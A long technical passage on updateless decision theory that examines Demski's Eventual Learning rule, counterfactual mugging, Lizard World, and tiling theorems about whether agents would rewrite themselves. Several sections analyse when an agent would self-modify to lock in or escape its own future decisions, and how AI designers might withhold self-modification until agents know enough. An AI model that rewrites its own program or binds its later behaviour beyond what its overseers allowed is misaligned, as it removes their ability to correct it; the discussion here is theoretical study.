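Write P₀ for the original prior and Pₙ for the same prior updated on everything the agent has observed up to time n. Eventual Learning is the rule that

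at each time t, the agent applies UDT with P_f(t) as its prior,

where f is a function that never decreases and grows without bound. By time t the agent has observed everything up to t, but it has absorbed only the observations up to f(t) into the prior it uses for decisions. The difference, t − f(t), is the lag.

If f(t) = t, the agent decides by its current beliefs, so it is fully updateful and refuses every counterfactual mugging. If f(t) is always 0, the agent uses its original prior forever, which is ordinary UDT. Demski's definition allows the first case but excludes the second, because it requires f to grow without bound, which means the agent eventually updates on each observation.

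The lag determines how long an entangled branch can keep influencing the agent after observations have ruled it out. It doesn't make the agent slow to react to news. If it rains in week 20, an agent using P₁₀ still opens an umbrella immediately, because UDT responds to observations as an updateful agent would unless a cross-branch entanglement interferes.

### One old coin and many new ones

Let f(t) be t/2, rounded down, and suppose an agent has known from the start that Omega exists and plays these games. In week 10, Omega reveals that a fair coin landed tails, and it returns every week to collect payment for that same toss.

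In week 10 the agent uses P₅, which still gives heads a probability of one half, so it pays. It keeps paying through week 19, when it uses P₉. In week 20 it uses P₁₀, which includes the result of the toss and gives heads a probability of zero, so the agent refuses to pay from then on. It has paid ten times and lost $1,000.

If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have predicted all this and handed over $10,000 in each of weeks 10 to 19, then stopped. Without discounting, the arrangement is worth 10 × $4,950, or $49,500, before the toss. That is much more than the nothing an updateful agent gets, but very little compared with the value of paying forever. With a discount factor of 0.999 a week, the ten payments are worth only about 1 percent of an endless series. Anyone who thought the endless series was a good deal will think this agent stops paying far too early.

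Now suppose Omega tosses a fresh coin every week. In week t the agent has updated only on results up to week t/2, so the prior it uses never includes the current toss. It pays whenever Omega asks, and over time it makes money in its actual branch. A one-week lag would be enough. Demski says in a footnote that he has a slow rate of learning in mind because he wants an agent that meets a series of independent coins to end up paying.

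One commenter objected that this doesn't escape the conflict between updating and not updating. In each decision, the agent can either benefit from the information or keep the strategic advantage of ignoring it, and facing many decisions only lets it use the information in some and ignore it in others. Demski didn't see a disagreement. He was thinking mainly of repeated situations, where he wanted the agent to accept Omega's offer a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time, to get part of the gain without sacrificing too much in any one branch. The schedule does this, but nothing about the coin or the money gives the agent a reason to stop after ten payments.

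### How the lizards lose their hold

The rule is more attractive in Lizard World. In the earlier version, the prior probability is one in a million and the reward for refusing Omega is $10 billion. Now the agent follows the schedule t/2, and Omega tosses a new coin each week. For simplicity, we assume that the lizards reward each week's refusal separately and that, as before, life on Earth is certain to lead to Omega's game.

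Suppose also that each week on Earth brings evidence that would have been half as likely in Lizard World. Then Pₙ gives the lizards a probability of about one in a million divided by 2ⁿ, so refusing is worth about $10,000/2ⁿ, while paying is worth just under $4,950. Once the agent has absorbed one week of evidence, refusing is worth about $5,000, so it still refuses. A second week of evidence lowers that value to about $2,500. The agent absorbs this second week's evidence in week 4 and pays Omega from then on.

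If the lizards offered a million times as much, the agent would need 21 weeks of evidence, so it would start paying in week 42. Because independent evidence lowers the lizards' probability exponentially, even an enormous increase in the reward gains them only a few months.

From then on, the agent treats it as settled that it lives on Earth and treats this week's coin as undecided. This is the combination that ordinary UDT couldn't produce. The agent also doesn't have to recognise the lizards as absurd, or even notice that they are in its prior, because it absorbs all its observations on the same schedule. (The rule doesn't help with Dai's god who never interferes, since there is no evidence against that god to absorb.)

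### Why applying UDT presupposes learning

Demski's argument for some rule of this kind starts from the purpose of UDT, which was designed to give the right answers in problems such as counterfactual mugging. But a realistic agent has to learn which problem it faces, and, as Lizard World illustrates, UDT doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on what it learns. Demski therefore calls the idea that UDT solves such problems "somewhat imaginary".

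Under Eventual Learning, the agent comes to act on its understanding of a problem if it has faced similar problems often enough before. In Nesov's original story, the agent has never heard of the game, and Omega explains the rules and reports the toss on the same visit. An agent that follows the schedule absorbs both facts together. Before it does, its prior gives Omega's game a tiny probability, and strange worlds can easily determine what it does. Afterward, it knows that the coin landed tails and refuses to pay. So the rule works for games that the agent has had time to learn about before the toss that matters, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will pay in the single mugging that made UDT famous.

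Another commenter went further, saying that an agent cannot both follow its prior perfectly and learn. On this view, an agent that learns must at some point move to something like updated beliefs, so it cannot stay entangled with a counterfactual world forever. The claim is right about entanglements that never expire, but it is too strong as a claim about learning in general, because a UDT agent drawing balls from an urn uses its evidence as well as any Bayesian.

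Someone can accept the argument and still reject the rule, because the argument shows only that what an agent learns about its situation has to affect its decisions somehow, and absorbing everything on a timetable is one way to achieve this. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to point out that a UDT agent can easily refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, and he says he isn't necessarily endorsing it as a true norm of rationality. He later describes the remedy more broadly, as changing the decision theory so that the agent eventually ignores entanglements that are too old, and calls updating on each piece of information the simplest way to do this. He also considers keeping UDT and limiting the entanglements in the prior, with a condition he calls Learning-UDT.

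### Choosing the schedule

The definition puts almost no constraints on f, and different choices produce very different agents. The table shows how often an agent pays when Omega reveals one toss and then asks for payment on it every week. Fractions are rounded down.

| f(t) | Toss revealed in week 10 | Toss revealed in week 100 |
|---|---|---|
| t | Never pays | Never pays |
| t − 5 | 5 payments (weeks 10 to 14) | 5 payments (weeks 100 to 104) |
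| t/2 | 10 payments (weeks 10 to 19) | 100 payments (weeks 100 to 199) |
| √t | 90 payments (weeks 10 to 99) | 9,900 payments (weeks 100 to 9,999) |
| 0 (ordinary UDT) | Pays forever | Pays forever |

Under the √t schedule, an agent that first sees the coin in week 100 will keep paying for about 190 years. The definition also allows slower schedules, such as updating on one week of observations every million weeks, in which case the agent would take around 19,000 years to update on its first week. Because the definition sets no deadline, it guarantees little about an agent with a limited lifetime.

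The results also depend on things that seem irrelevant to the merits of Omega's offer. Under t/2, an agent pays ten times if it meets the coin in week 10, but a hundred times if it meets the same coin in week 100. Under √t, the number of payments also depends on the unit of time. If we count in days instead of weeks, the agent sees the week-10 coin on day 70 and stops paying on day 4,900, which is in week 700 instead of week 100.

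The t/2 schedule still has an advantage over a fixed lag of five weeks. Suppose Omega reveals a toss in week w and collects only once, L weeks later. An agent with a lag of five weeks will never pay if L is five or more. An agent using t/2 will pay whenever L is less than w, because it won't have absorbed the toss by then. Once it is more than a year old, it will pay on any newly revealed toss that Omega collects on within a year. It also eventually absorbs every fact. A schedule can do both if f(t) and the lag t − f(t) each grow without bound.

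But as the lag grows, the agent takes longer to act on what it learns. In week 1,000, an agent using t/2 makes decisions without using anything it learned in the last 500 weeks. If a strange hypothesis predicted something for week 600 and the prediction failed, the agent has known for almost eight years that the hypothesis is false, but the hypothesis can still influence its decisions. The lag makes the agent reliable in long deals with Omega, but it also makes the agent obey the imaginary lizards for longer. Demski doesn't propose a way of choosing f that balances the two.

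### Why age should matter

Age seems an odd reason to ignore an entanglement. In the repeated mugging, the link between heads and tails is as credible in week 20 as in week 10, since Omega is just as reliable and the toss was just as fair. The agent stops paying only because it has known the result for long enough. The size of the prize on heads affects whether the agent pays while the toss is undecided in its prior, but not when the toss becomes settled. The agent would stop at the same time whether the prize were $10 million a week or barely large enough to make the deal worthwhile.

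The best defence of going by age is probably that agents tend to learn general facts before particular ones. An agent learns what sort of planet it lives on long before it learns how this week's coin landed, so absorbing old information first will usually remove the lizards and leave the coin. Going by age also requires no judgment about which parts of the prior are sensible, which is useful if the prior is broad and nobody has inspected it.

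The defence fails when the facts arrive in the opposite order. Suppose Omega reveals its toss in week 10, and the agent's first evidence against Lizard World, which is conclusive, arrives in week 50. With the schedule t/2, the agent updates on the toss in week 20 and on the evidence against Lizard World in week 100. From week 50 to week 99, it knows that there are no lizards but still obeys them, even though it gave up a credible deal with Omega in week 20. A rule based on credibility would drop the lizards and keep the deal, but it would need an account of what makes an entanglement credible, apart from its prior probability.

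### Offers that take a long time to settle

Letting entanglements lapse can lose the agent money when the predictor is real and the payment is due late. Suppose Omega reveals in week 10 that the coin landed tails and asks for $100 in week 30. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. By week 30, an agent using t/2 has updated on the toss, so it refuses, and the deal that was worth $4,950 before the toss is worth nothing. The same agent would have paid if Omega had kept the result in a sealed envelope until week 30. Before the toss, the agent would therefore pay some money to avoid learning the result early.

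An agent that updates late can do even worse when a deal requires repeated payments. Suppose that on tails Omega asks for $100 a week for thirty weeks, starting in week 10, and that on heads it gives $300,000 only if it predicts all thirty payments. Without discounting, completing the deal is worth $148,500 before the toss. An agent that begins paying under its old prior, without foreseeing that it will stop, pays for ten weeks and then refuses. It loses $1,000 on tails and gets nothing on heads, so its behaviour is worth −$500, compared with $0 for refusing at the start. If it foresees that it will stop, it refuses immediately and loses only the opportunity. Demski's definition specifies the prior for each decision but not what the agent expects of its later decisions, so it doesn't determine which of these an agent would do.

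Deterrence has the same weakness. A country that can retaliate on the day of an attack will do so while it still uses a prior from before the attack, so its threat is credible. If its only weapon is a twenty-year embargo, it may lift the embargo once it has updated on the attack. A potential attacker who foresees this only has to be willing to wait. Agents in this position have an incentive to bind themselves in advance, or to rewrite themselves so that they no longer update.

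### Commitments between similar versions

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggested a different reason for giving some branches less influence. They described updatelessness as coordination between possible versions of an agent, such as the one that sees heads and the one that sees tails. On this view, coordination becomes harder or less informative as versions grow more distant from one another, although a stronger version can coordinate with those further away. The agent would then have many local commitments, each linking fairly closely related versions, instead of ordinary UDT's single policy for everything it might observe.

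The commenter also wanted these commitments to be open to renegotiation. A commitment can be treated as an agent that can grow more capable and coordinate with other commitments its makers couldn't reach. It would therefore be a mistake to commit to a strategy that refuses to coordinate later with other forms it might have taken.

This explains both of Demski's examples more naturally if distance means how different two versions are. Just after the toss, the heads version and the tails version differ in one observation. A version that grew up among lizards differs from the Earth version in almost everything, so a local commitment wouldn't include it, whether the evidence against Lizard World arrived in week 1 or week 50. Age would still matter indirectly, because after several years one version has received a great deal of money while the other has been losing $100 a week, and the two may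 no longer have much in common.

The suggestion is only a few sentences long, and it doesn't define distance or say how far a commitment should extend. It also fits counterfactual mugging less well than it first appears, because Omega does the predicting and the heads version doesn't have to understand or contact the tails version. Omega can still predict accurately and pay the $10,000 however far apart the two versions have grown. Renegotiation has a similar difficulty. If the tails version can withdraw whenever paying no longer suits it, Omega can predict the withdrawal and give the heads version nothing.

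## Whether an agent that updates late would rewrite itself

An agent that expects to stop paying Omega one day may be able to rewrite itself so that it keeps paying. The imaginary critic in Demski's 2024 essay argues against Eventual Learning on the grounds that an agent that updates isn't dynamically consistent, so it has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't. If that's right, an agent built to follow Eventual Learning would remove that rule from itself as soon as it could.

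### How strong the incentive is

The argument has four steps:

1. When the agent absorbs a fact into the prior it uses for decisions, its choices change. In the repeated mugging, it stops paying.
2. The agent can foresee this change.
3. By the prior the agent is using now, the later choice is worse than continuing to pay.
4. If the agent can bind its later self or rewrite its own program, it will do so, provided that this costs less than the loss it prevents.

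The fourth step depends on the size of the loss. Suppose the agent discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 a week and absorbs the result of the toss in week N. Suppose also that Omega counts a payment the agent has bound itself to make as a payment like any other. Until week N, the agent values each payment at $4,950. If the agent binds itself in week n, it secures all the payments from week N onward, which are then worth

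4,950 × 0.99ᴺ⁻ⁿ / 0.01 dollars.

For an update in week 1,000, this gives the following values.

| Week in which the agent considers binding itself | Value of binding |
|---|---|
| 0 | $21 |
| 500 | $3,252 |
| 900 | $181,186 |
| 999 | $490,050 |

In week 0, paying forever is worth $495,000, so the update reduces the plan's value by less than one part in twenty thousand. If a lock costs $1,000, the agent won't buy one yet. But the value of a lock grows by about 1 percent a week, and one installed in week 999 works as well as one installed at the start. The agent can wait until the last moment, so a slow schedule only delays its incentive to buy a lock.

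The incentive reverses in week 1,000, when the agent starts giving heads a probability of zero. It then sees the lock as an obligation to lose $100 a week forever, which costs $10,000 at this discount rate, so it would pay up to that amount for a key. Somebody who knew the schedule could sell the agent the lock one week and the key the next.

The tiny figure for week 0 also depends on how impatient the agent is. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same update costs about $1.8 million of the plan's $4.95 million, so the agent has a strong reason from the beginning to prevent it.

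### What the agent would lock in

The argument does not distinguish good entanglements from bad ones. In the weekly version of Lizard World, an agent using the schedule t/2 started paying Omega in week 4, once it had updated on enough evidence against the lizards.

By the agent's original prior, refusing Omega is worth about $5,050 a week more than paying. In week 0, the agent therefore expects this improvement, in which it starts paying in week 4 and never stops, to lose it about $485,000, again with a discount factor of 0.99. This is almost as much as the agent in the previous example would pay in week 999 to protect its deal with Omega. If this agent can rewrite itself in week 0, it will make itself obey the lizards permanently.

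If the agent can first rewrite itself in week 4, it will already be using a prior that includes two weeks of evidence, and it will lock in that prior instead. From then on it will ignore the lizards and pay Omega whenever there is a new coin, which is what we wanted. The two agents start with the same prior and the same schedule, but they behave differently forever because one of them could edit its program a month earlier.

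*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that a sufficiently powerful updateful agent would stop updating if it could, but only for its future decisions. It finds no strong reason for the agent to ignore what it already knows or undo updates it has already made. Suppose an agent first learns that a coin landed tails, and only then hears that Omega would have paid it $1,000 on heads if it were disposed to turn down $10 on tails. The post says that taking the $10 seems best at that point, but treats whether to adopt UDT then as a subtle question.

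This limits what the critic can conclude. The incentive to self-modify gives an agent a reason to keep the prior it has when it gets the chance to rewrite itself, but not to go back to the prior it had at birth, which the original form of UDT uses. An updateful agent that rewrites itself at forty will have a permanent prior that includes forty years of evidence and gives almost no weight to the lizards.

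### Inconsistent plans in the philosophy of choice

Economists and philosophers studied agents that abandon their plans long before anyone proposed UDT. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz analysed people who plan to save money and then spend it because they give extra weight to whatever is immediate. If they foresee this, they can bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan among those they will carry out. The philosopher Edward McClennen later defended *resolute choice*, in which a person adopts the best plan and then sticks to it because they adopted it, even though nothing forces them to.

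Unlike Strotz's spender, the late updater never changes its values. Only its beliefs change, in response to good evidence. Its earlier and later selves disagree only because of the entanglement between heads and tails.

Philosophers disagree about how much such conflicts count against a theory of choice. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the second is a quarter, and so on. Each piece gives Eve utility equal to its share of the apple, but if she accepts infinitely many, she'll be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. Accepting any single piece doesn't change whether the total number is finite or infinite, so under both CDT and EDT she should accept each one. She eats the whole apple and ends up 9 units worse off than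 if she had refused every piece, which she could have known beforehand.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who presented the case in 2004, concluded that it shows only how useful it is to be able to bind oneself, and that standard decision theory isn't at fault. Their reason was that Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself to stop after some finite number of pieces. Meacham calls the principle behind this defence the Binding Principle: if a theory gives counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory.

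A defender of updating could use the same principle to blame the missing lock, since the late updater loses money in long deals only when it has no lock. Meacham rejects the principle because giving Eve a way to bind herself adds options and so changes her problem. Doing well in the new problem doesn't excuse bad advice in the old one. He compares this to a story in which a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has almost certainly predicted his choice and will meet him there. The man would have an even chance of surviving if he could choose by flipping a coin that Death can't predict. That is a reason to want such a coin, but it doesn't help us evaluate a theory's advice to a man who doesn't have one.

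Meacham accepts that a theory isn't at fault if *no* rule could do better without binding. But some rules can, and he constructs one. Let a comprehensive strategy be a plan that assigns an action to every decision problem the agent might face. Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* scores each strategy by

Σ (initial credence in a world, given the strategy) × (initial utility of that world)

and tells the agent to do whatever the highest-scoring strategy prescribes. The agent does what it would have bound itself to do, without needing to bind itself. The rule is very close to UDT, although Meacham presented it without Dai's idea of the agent as a program with several copies.

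Cohesive decision theory also differs from McClennen's approach on Nesov's original mugging. Meacham notes that proposals such as McClennen's require an agent to have planned or committed itself earlier. Nesov's agent had never heard of the game before the toss, so it has no earlier plan to stick to. Cohesive decision theory needs only the agent's initial credences, so under its evidential version the agent should pay, as under UDT.

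### Whether consistency is a requirement

These points show that an agent can be consistent without a lock, and that defenders of a theory can't dismiss every failure of consistency as bad luck. They don't settle whether a rational agent *must* be consistent.

Meacham asks when a decision rule recommends itself. A rule does so if the behaviour of someone who follows it is among the behaviours the rule ranks highest. EDT fails this test in a game with two transparent boxes. The second box always contains $1,000, and a predictor has put $1 million in the first if it expected the agent to take only that one. Once an EDT agent can see the contents, it takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the first box empty. Beforehand, EDT would have ranked a policy of taking only the first box much higher. Meacham regards such failures as a prima facie reason to look for another rule.

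But Meacham doesn't expect a good rule to recommend itself in every situation. Suppose an agent has seen a coin land heads and knows it will forget this before it can bet. It would now prefer that its later self bet on heads, whatever that self believes. This doesn't discredit the rule, because the later self will be choosing with worse information. Meacham makes similar exceptions for agents whose values will change or who expect to give in to temptation.

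The late updater can't use any of these excuses, because its values are stable and its later beliefs contain more information than its earlier ones. In Lizard World, however, this difference in information works in its favour. The earlier self objects that its successor will stop obeying the lizards, but it has never seen Earth, so its objection is weak evidence that the successor is making a mistake. In the case of Omega's coin, the earlier self is also less informed, but its objection is stronger because the coin was fair, the offer was real, and the agent would have gained from the arrangement on average.

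Meacham considers the objection that it is unreasonable for an agent to act on its initial credences instead of its current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" just means what standard decision theory prescribes, the objection assumes its conclusion. That is a fair reply to someone who says updating is reasonable by definition, but it doesn't help someone who agrees that consistency is valuable and thinks their initial credences were poor. Meacham also finds it arbitrary to use the first credences an agent happened to have. He prefers the credences it *ought* to have without any evidence, so the rule depends on a standard for good priors.

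*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests treating consistency as separate from rational choice, something like cooperating with your past self. Its author hopes this will make the theory's recommendations easier to accept for people who find them absurd. One reader objected that the proposal gives up too much, because it would have us force our future selves to be irrational before we've ruled out a more elegant account of rationality.

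The suggestion fits the examples quite well. We usually have some reason to cooperate with a past self, but how much depends on what that self knew and wanted. A strict requirement of consistency would bind the agent just as firmly in the lizard example as in the fair coin example. Consistency alone also can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one, since the agent that never uses an umbrella for the lizards' sake is perfectly consistent. Consistency therefore seems more plausible as one value among others, although anyone who treats it that way has to accept that some agents will pay to prevent their own later choices.

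### A theorem for agents that choose the whole policy

Demski replied to the critic in 2024 that nobody had shown UDT to be any better in this respect. A design *tiles* if an agent built that way doesn't prefer to change its later self into something else. Demski knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles, so the critic was comparing the known instability of updating with a conjecture about UDT.

Earlier research on tiling mostly considered agents that act only after proving that an action meets some standard. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for these agents. It implies, roughly, that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that everything it proves is true, so such an agent struggles to justify trusting a successor that relies on proofs in an equally powerful system. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities,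 but he didn't prove that any such agent tiles.

In March 2025, seven months after Demski's essay, Demski and colleagues presented some basic theorems as mathematical sketches. They say that an agent at one moment *trusts* itself at another moment if it would not prefer to modify that other self when given the chance.

Demski and colleagues' first theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. Some of the available actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond in specified ways to specified observations. For every policy, they define an *effective policy* that looks the same from the outside but contains no self-modification. They replace each self-modification with an imitation and write the actions it would have forced directly into the policy. For example, a robot that would have rewired itself with a soldering iron only pretends to, and later chooses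 the actions the new wiring would have forced.

The theorem needs one main assumption, Policy Fairness. If two policies have the same effective policy, the agent must expect the same utility from both:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π₁) = E(u | π₂).

This rules out environments that penalise an agent for how it computes its choices. An environment can fairly penalise an agent for walking east, since the agent could walk somewhere else, but not for being written in a particular programming language.

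The proof is short. Any policy m that includes self-modification has an effective policy, eff(m), that behaves the same way without self-modification. Policy Fairness implies that the agent expects the same utility from both, so m can't be strictly better than every policy without self-modification. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent.

In the repeated mugging, installing a lock in week 999 that forces payment from then on amounts to the same policy as paying voluntarily every week. Both are worth $495,000 at the start. UDT would pay anyway, so it gains nothing from the lock, which the late updater values highly.

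The critic's conjecture is therefore true for UDT 1.1 in fair environments. Demski and colleagues don't find the result very satisfying, though, because one calculation selects everything the agent will ever do, so one self never has to rely on another whose choice it doesn't yet know. They want a theorem that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle in 2013. That principle requires tiling results to allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what its later self will do and has to trust it for more general reasons.

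### A theorem for agents that choose one action at a time

UDT 1.0 is more suitable because it picks one response at a time and is uncertain about the others, but it doesn't always tile. In the game with the red and green buttons, an agent presses red if it thinks the probability that its other press is green is below one third. Suppose that during the first round it can also rewrite itself to press green in the second. Pressing green in the first round and rewriting itself is worth $10, while pressing red is worth at most $5, so the agent strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

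Demski and colleagues first rule out such cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good to the agent when considered separately. With this assumption and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They call the new assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it more or less stipulates that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

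Their third theorem replaces these assumptions with five others, which require the agent to reason about its own decision procedure:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: each self-modification changes only one response and cannot force further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: rewriting yourself now so that you do b later is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite yourself now and doing b later anyway.
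- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent expects a later response chosen by a search for the best pair of actions to do at least as well as the best specific pair it can name.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, though it needn't know which action that will produce.

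Suppose an agent is considering a modification that would force it to do b later. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this modification is worth as much as an imitation followed by b, which can't be worth more than the best available pair of actions. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well by taking the best action now and leaving the later response to the search. Action Coordination implies that UDT 1.0 will choose the same later response as the search, and by Knowledge of Decision Procedure the agent already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0. It therefore loses nothing by taking the best ordinary action now and leaving its later self unmodified.

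This agent trusts itself because of how it makes decisions, without having to know what it will decide. Demski and colleagues regard that as real progress, but the proof needs the agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations, and they know of no realistic way to do this. They also describe Faith in Joint Argmax as very demanding, because the agent has to estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. They attribute both problems to the lack of a good theory of agents with limited computing power.

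Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". Rewriting a single response is a much more modest change than permanently stopping updating, which changes an agent's responses to endlessly many future observations. The third theorem therefore doesn't cover the modification that matters most in the dispute over Eventual Learning. They expect that others can weaken the limits considerably, but they think some will remain in any realistic theorem about learning agents. An agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never reach a time when it has observed all the consequences.

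This last point is also a problem for the critic. The late updater's lock is permanent, so the agent has to evaluate it using the beliefs it has at the time. In week 0 those beliefs are its original prior, including the part about lizards, and if the agent adopts the lock, it can never reconsider.

### When a later choice is evidence of different things

Agents that use their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do may be a counterexample to tiling. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who each choose a successor to play a game for them. Each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can choose a successor that never sends money, or an updateless one that uses her prior to evaluate its options. Bob has the same choice, and Alice thinks he is equally likely to pick either kind.

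Alice's prior implies that if she and Bob both choose updateless successors, the two successors will almost certainly act alike. Her updateless successor therefore treats its own decision to send money as evidence that Bob's successor, if also updateless, will send money too. It calculates that sending is worth −$1 + ½ × $10 = $4 and that keeping the dollar is worth nothing, so it sends the money.

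But Alice follows EDT, and she thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what any successor will do. Suppose she expects Bob's successor to send money if it is updateless. She then expects to receive $5 on average whichever successor she picks. Her own updateless successor would also spend $1, leaving her with $4 on average, compared with $5 if she picks the one that never sends money. She therefore picks the one that never sends money, even though she and the updateless successor use the same prior.

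Finnveden assumes throughout that neither side can observe or predict the other's choice. If both could see which successor the other had picked, the updateless one would be much better for Alice. Finnveden suspects the result holds more generally. An EDT agent would want its successor to benefit those whose choices were correlated with the agent's own when it made the successor, and to ignore any correlations the successor acquires later. Such a successor isn't an updateless agent in the usual sense, and Finnveden doesn't know exactly what algorithm it would follow.

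A commenter on Demski's essay extended the argument to agents that are already updateless. According to an updateless agent's prior, a later decision may be correlated with facts that an earlier one isn't. The earlier self would then have a reason to stop the later self from acting on those correlations, so the agent wouldn't tile.

This directly conflicts with Fine-Grained Fairness. If Alice's earlier choice forces her side to keep the dollar, she expects to get $5. If her updateless successor decides to keep the dollar, its decision is evidence that Bob's successor will keep his too, so the expected value is zero. Her side does the same thing in both cases, so Fine-Grained Fairness would require both to be worth the same.

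Demski answered that every tiling result depends on assumptions, and that the interesting question is when a theory tiles. He would exclude the counterexample by assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. He admitted that this is a big assumption but expected to need something like it to justify UDT. In his view, a fair environment responds only to what the agent does, not to how it decides, and whether the agent decides now or later is part of how it decides.

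The commenter agreed that this assumption would probably defeat the counterexample but doubted that it is usually true. Suppose a human programmer decides whether to build an AI that will take a certain action, and a thousand years later the superintelligence that grew out of it decides whether to take that action. The programmer's decision would presumably correlate mostly with the decisions of other humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's mostly with the decisions of other superintelligences, so it would be surprising if the two were evidence of the same things.

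I find the rejoinder convincing for cases like this.

 

The gap is much smaller for an agent that installs a lock in week 999 to control its actions in week 1,000, because its selves in those two weeks are almost identical. The counterexample is also weaker in Omega's game, where the agent benefits because Omega predicts its behaviour. The earlier figure of $490,050 relied on the same kind of fairness assumption, since Omega counted forced payments as payments. If Omega rewarded only unforced payments, the lock would cost $100 a week on tails and earn nothing on heads, so the agent wouldn't want it.

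Demski treats assumptions like these as sanity checks. He would first prove that UDT behaves well in the easier cases, then check that it does something reasonable in the others. If an updateless agent whose correlations change over time chose a sensible successor instead of a copy of itself, he would count that as a success. He thinks UDT may well need a more general replacement, but he expects that his own version will still need an assumption that excludes this counterexample.

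### Whether a broad prior would lead an agent to give up UDT

Demski also made a stronger claim against the critic, that an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself. His better reason is that it would do so because of its ignorance. He also argued that if he can see UDT's problem with learning, a rational agent can see it too.

The theorems' fairness assumptions concern what the agent *expects*, so a strange enough prior can violate them even if the real world is fair. The original lizards reward behaviour, which Policy Fairness allows. But a broad prior will also include lizards who inspect the agent's program and reward it for no longer running UDT. If these lizards have a probability of one in a million and offer $10 billion, the agent expects to gain $10,000 by rewriting itself, and it will do so unless other considerations outweigh that gain. The theorems don't apply to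 such an agent. Whether a typical broad prior would produce this preference depends on how far worlds that punish rewriting offset worlds that reward it, which nobody has settled.

Even if the agent does rewrite itself, it won't necessarily get better at learning, because it changes for the sake of imaginary lizards, and they could just as easily want it to adopt something worse than UDT.

Demski's other reason assumes that the agent would see its inability to learn as a defect. We see it as one because we evaluate the agent using what we know about Earth. But the agent evaluates a rewrite by its original prior, under which obeying the lizards is still the best policy. If the environment is fair, Theorem 1 implies that a UDT 1.1 agent won't prefer to change. It can understand Demski's criticism without having a motive to act on it.

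An agent can therefore endorse itself and still act badly. An agent that has absorbed enough evidence to ignore the lizards can act well without endorsing itself, since it would still pay for a lock to protect a deal with Omega. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* favors this second kind of agent for AI designers. The critic usually argues that if agents want to stop updating, designers should build them not to update. The post calls this "premature tiling". A new UDT agent with a broad prior would make sacrifices for universes that its designers already know aren't theirs, and the designers would see those sacrifices as pure losses unless the agent's prior is close to their own beliefs.

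The post therefore recommends that agents keep updating at least until they know more than their designers. Designers could ensure this by giving agents no means of modifying themselves until then, but they would have to accept an agent that doesn't tile, which the post considers a reasonable tradeoff. They could also try to build an agent that doesn't want to modify itself early on, for example by choosing its prior very carefully. The post suggests that people who want to adopt UDT themselves start from a reasonably recent set of beliefs, such as everything they know now.

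This advice works only if someone outside the agent can judge when it has learned enough. An agent making that judgement itself would use the prior it had at the time, and in Lizard World it would stop learning in week 0. It could safely have the ability to rewrite itself from the start only if the lizards were never worth obeying under its prior.

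## Second remedy: keep UDT and limit the entanglements in the prior

If the lizards were never worth obeying under an agent's prior, the agent wouldn't need to update late, and it would have no conflict with its later self. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* contains a condition meant to pick out priors of this kind, which Demski calls Learning-UDT. P₀ is again the original prior, and Pₙ is the same prior updated on what the agent has actually observed up to time n. An agent satisfies Learning-UDT if

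for each n, there is a time tₙ after which all its decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.

For n = 0, the condition requires every decision after t₀ to be optimal according to the agent's original prior, as UDT does. An agent that satisfies the condition is therefore a UDT agent, except perhaps in its early behaviour, which the condition doesn't restrict. But the same decisions must eventually be optimal according to P₁, P₂ and so on as well. Since each Pₙ is P₀ updated on evidence, whether this is possible depends on P₀ and on what the agent observes. Learning-UDT therefore keeps UDT's decision rule and restricts the prior, whereas Eventual Learning allows any prior and changes the rule.

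The condition doesn't require the agent to act on a fact as soon as it learns it, so the agent can still pay in counterfactual muggings. Suppose the agent knows from the start that Omega tosses a new coin every week. In week 100, the priors P₀ to P₉₉ all assign probability one half to each side of that week's coin, so the agent should pay according to all of them. An agent that always pays agrees with P₅ from week 6 onward and with P₉₉ from week 100 onward. It satisfies Learning-UDT and keeps paying as long as there are new coins.

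Demski says in a footnote that a completely updateful agent, which uses Pₙ at time n, also satisfies Learning-UDT. That can't be right in general, because in the game with new coins the updateful agent refuses to pay every week, although paying is better according to P₀ every week. The remark is true of Eventual Learning, which allows f(t) = t. An updateful agent satisfies Learning-UDT only if its choices are eventually also the best ones according to P₀, as they would be in a world without entanglements.

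### Lasting agreement with every Pₙ

A commenter on the essay didn't see why Learning-UDT implies UDT, since an agent might skip some Pₙ entirely, get stuck on P₉, or act on P₀ at some point without sticking with it afterward. Demski replied that the statement probably needed clarifying. For each n, there has to be a time after which *all* the agent's decisions are consistent with Pₙ, so it isn't enough to act on each Pₙ at least once and then move on.

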